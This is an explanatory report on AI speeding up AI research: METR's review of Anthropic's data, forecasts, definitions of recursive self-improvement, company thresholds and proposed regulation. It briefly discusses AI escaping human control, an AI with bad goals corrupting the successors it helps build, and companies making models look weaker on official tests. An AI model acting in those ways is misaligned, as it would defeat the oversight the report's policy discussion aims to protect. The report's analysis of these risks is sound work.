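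Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a real risk if the speed-up comes from a research method that others could copy. The argument also suits a company with commercial secrets, and McCandlish acknowledged the commercial reason too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

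METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic refused a few of METR's data requests and dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to go easy on them, though it openly criticised the redactions.

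An earlier disagreement shows what outsiders can miss. Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions is the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a best estimate slightly under two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators was 1.97.

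The uncertainty was too large for anyone to reliably tell 1.97 from 2. Readers of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when Anthropic could not tell which side it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

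### How forecasters responded

Some people had expected fast progress before METR's study. In May 2026, Clark's *Import AI 455* gave a more than 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A more cautious forecast, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the same date at just under 30%, though that was nearly double the author's previous estimate.

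METR's study changed several forecasts. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, since the companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months.

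The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had already shortened its forecasts earlier in the year, when its co-founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an AI that could fully automate coding from late 2029 to an earlier date. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI research does not reach the speed-up that METR found until early 2027. 80,000 Hours points out that if METR is right, events may be a few months ahead of the scenario.

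The forecasts that changed after METR's study changed because of it, so they don't independently confirm its conclusion. They do show that the evidence persuaded people who study the question for a living, including some who had expected much less.

Other forecasts extrapolate from recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who did this with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does. On this trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share has risen from almost nothing to about a quarter in only a few months, and the projects AI can already handle are likely to be the easiest. If the remaining ones depend on judgement about what is worth doing, the share could level off well before it reaches 100%.

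### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A lasting boost and an accelerating loop can look the same at first. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on the index in one year and 20 in the next, after its researchers start using AI agents. If the agents give a single boost, the models will gain 20 points again in the third year. If the better models speed up research further, the third-year gain might be 30 or 40 points. The first two years are identical, and METR had only one year of data after October 2025.

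The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster around April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. People had found a better way to train models, and no self-improving loop was needed to explain the change. When Epoch AI compared different curves on data from 2023 onwards, two separate straight lines predicted new results best on three of its four measures of progress, ahead of a curve that kept getting steeper. Those results concern the earlier acceleration, but they show that steady progress can follow a sudden change of pace.

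METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It also found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop progress over the next year, though its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. Further acceleration is therefore a serious possibility, but it would show a self-sustaining loop only if it continued without companies hiring more people or buying more chips.

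To tell whether the feedback loop is strengthening or fading, researchers would need the rate of progress, number of staff and amount of compute for several successive generations of models. The loop would be strengthening if each generation sped up research more than the last, after accounting for the extra staff and compute. If those gains shrank, the loop would be fading, even if the index kept rising quickly. Researchers would also need estimates of how well AI researchers can work with fewer experiments, to judge whether a shortage of compute was likely to stop the loop.

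A company could also measure AI's contribution directly by choosing research projects at random and having their teams work with last year's model. It would have to compare research results, such as how much compute a new training method saves, rather than lines of code or researchers' impressions. The experiment would slow the company's progress somewhat, and teams used to the newest model might work badly without it, as METR's trials with programmers suggest. But it would separate AI's effect from that of new staff, new data and ideas people would have had anyway.

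The time between generations also matters. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, but their development probably overlapped, so each one may not have helped to build the next. To find out, a company would have to record which models its researchers used at each stage and how long a better model took to affect the training of its successor.

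## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and who wants it limited

In October 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist. He said Google's researchers and models were working together on the next models. Anthropic, which used the term differently, had described similar work in June and concluded that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not yet arrived.

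### Definitions in use in 2026

Under the loosest definition, any help that AI gives in building AI counts as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in their note for METR, attribute this usage to Karpathy, Musk and Patel, among others. Ord deliberately uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work, where the AI builds a separate successor, and where the gains soon run out. This lets him compare strong and weak loops using the same equations, but it makes the question of whether the process has begun much less interesting.

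Favaro and Clark of Anthropic count AI development as recursive self-improvement only if an AI system builds its successor with full autonomy. In his newsletter, Clark called this the "maximalist" version. Cunningham quotes him contrasting it with a "more prosaic" version, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies.

Other definitions depend on how fast AI improves. Whitfill and Cunningham cite Lambert, who requires feedback strong enough to make AI improve faster than exponentially. In their own technical work, they avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask whether an acceleration would sustain itself without growth in outside inputs. This is a separate question from whether AI does all the work, since progress could slow in a laboratory run entirely by AI as good ideas became harder to find, or accelerate for years in one with human managers.

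*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, and introduces a taxonomy of the activities involved. It finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

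*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, describes five stages of AI self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first stage follows improvement procedures that human engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Later it decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth stage it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it.

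These stages describe which decisions the AI makes, so a system can be halfway up the scale without getting better at making improvements. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) place their system at the first three stages. Their coding agent writes a program for a two-armed robot, studies how it fails in simulation and repairs it. Repairing the previous version worked better than rewriting it from scratch in all eight controlled comparisons. But the agent's weights, prompts and method of diagnosing faults stayed the same.

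Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham also quotes, proposed milestones that avoid the term "recursive self-improvement". AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would make the work more productive.

### Has it begun?

Suppose a coding agent writes 80% of an AI lab's code, including code for training the next model, while people choose the projects and check the results. Anthropic reported passing 80% in May 2026.

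| Definition | Has it begun? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any help from AI in building AI, as Ord uses the term | Yes | The agent's code goes into the next model |
| Clark's "prosaic" version | Perhaps | It depends on whether the productivity gains compound |
| Acceleration without growing outside inputs | Unknown | The share of code doesn't show how fast progress would be with the same staff and chips |
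| RAND's description | In part | The agent automates some of the research but doesn't set the agenda |
| The five-stage scale | Yes, at a low stage | The agent carries out improvements and may choose some of the methods |
| Favaro and Clark's definition | No | People still direct the design of the successor |

The definition in this report's first section, in which each gain raises the ability to make the next, gives no clear answer either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that growing AI participation does not by itself show a sustained process of this kind. Two laboratories could both report that AI writes 80% of their code, even if only one had agents that sped up research more with each generation.

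Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says the 80% figure does not show genuine recursive self-improvement. He says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, but people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He adds that they also have to check its code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that does not work.

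Yang's second reason is getting weaker. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the results. The first reason has held up better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

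People who agree on a definition can still disagree about how close AI is to meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now to sustain an acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Both estimates rest on limited public data, and Naam says he could be wrong.

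### Doubts and alarm

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press story, he says that attempts to have AI train new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

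Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to those leaps. He argues that AI works far faster than people, so development speeds up as AI does more of it. He points to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing a growing share of the company's research. He calls letting it take over completely "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

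Thickstun and Aguirre could both be right about what has happened so far, because Thickstun is describing AI that helps and Aguirre is describing AI that takes over. Aguirre's argument about speed is strongest for writing code and analysing results. It is weaker for experiments, because the available chips limit how fast experiments can run.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term is. Genewein and colleagues had already answered this by saying that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. Salvaggio also quotes the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. A critic can therefore ask a more practical question about each loop, namely what the signal is and how good it is. Karpathy's autoresearch used a model's success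 at predicting text, which is easy to measure, but nobody has an equally good signal for whether a research question is worth asking.

Salvaggio attributes much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems with answers that a computer can check. He doubts this will carry over to the rest of research. In a 2026 experiment he cites, AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and the human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

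He compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and produces a howl. The comparison fits poorly when the loop includes real measurements, since an experiment can show that a new training method is worse. It fits better when AI systems with the same training judge each other's ideas and share the same blind spots.

### What 25 researchers said

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed researchers about AI that does AI research. The results appear in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. It found seven of the 25 through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine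 were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 said AI might develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, though 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

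Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising a groundbreaking idea before anyone has tried it. One student said raising the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. They had also watched earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong. But the companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have a financial reason to exaggerate it.

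The interviewers defined automated AI research as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most capable models. A coding agent that writes 80% of a lab's code arguably meets this definition already, but the people who called automated AI research a severe risk may have been picturing something closer to full automation. The sample was also small and not random, and it deliberately included people who had written about the subject. Field developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the researchers' positions for the main comparisons. So 20 out of 25 is a poor estimate for AI researchers as a whole.

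The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. Another pointed out that even a compiler optimisation could count as self-improvement. Field and colleagues quote a statement by AI scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Read literally, that rule is also too broad, because it could apply to a junk mail filter. Almost all of the 25 researchers favoured making companies disclose more.

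### Company thresholds

In 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses dangerous abilities. As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts, it warned that an AI could improve itself and so become more capable of further improvements. The resulting burst of progress might leave people too little time to react. AI companies have since written thresholds for this risk:

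| Company and document | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| | "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate |
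| | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years of it into one |

Most of these thresholds measure speed or the ability to replace researchers, and none depends on the share of code that AI writes. A company could therefore cross one while people still made the important decisions. If AI doubled the pace of progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

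OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security when a model reaches the High level for self-improvement. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Random Archivist reports that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026. A few days before METR's study came out, Anthropic said in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. That wording, which Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, is more cautious than 80,000 Hours' report that the company had already crossed the threshold.

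The companies wrote these rules themselves, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still change their rules, including by loosening a threshold, if they publish the change and explain why.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. Fortune reported that several leading industry figures had joined such a call, amid fears of AI escaping human control.

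Ord gives several reasons for restricting recursive self-improvement. It could speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad goals could also corrupt every later system it helped to build. His possible restrictions include careful monitoring, monthly limits on how much AI's abilities may increase, enforced pauses and bans on certain methods.

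Some people inside the companies want them to act without waiting for an agreement. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, and who wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". In June, however, Favaro and Clark had said they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argued that a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Verifying an agreement would also be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

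Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. But he worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, and to neglect economic growth, national security and competition with other countries. In CNA's report, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put American companies several months ahead of China's. A lead that size leaves some room for a short pause, but a long one would be much harder to defend if China did not join.

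Other companies are openly trying to build self-improving AI. Conitzer names the start-ups Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* explains why the Japanese company is setting up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo. Japan has much less computing power than the United States or China, so Sakana wants methods that need less of it. The Chinese company Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

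Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. OpenAI paused some of its training work after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and it wants the law to require companies to disclose their progress towards self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues found that no AI company yet reports systematically on how much of its research is done by AI.

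### What governments have proposed

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its preamble mentions models that train other models among the risks to consider. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how much of their AI development they may automate.

In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The speech created no legal duty for any company.

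The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, contains the most direct proposal for a limit. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the act would let the government restrict how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. The draft has one Republican backer.

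A speed limit on AI progress would require a way to measure that progress. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a company that released a new model every three months would show a jump of about 3.5 points each time, so a regulator setting a monthly limit would have to average progress over a longer period. Companies might also have a reason to make their models look weaker on the official tests. Evaluators would need to test unreleased models too, since a company could use them for research long before selling them.

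IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government first improve its ability to understand the problem. It proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which would write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
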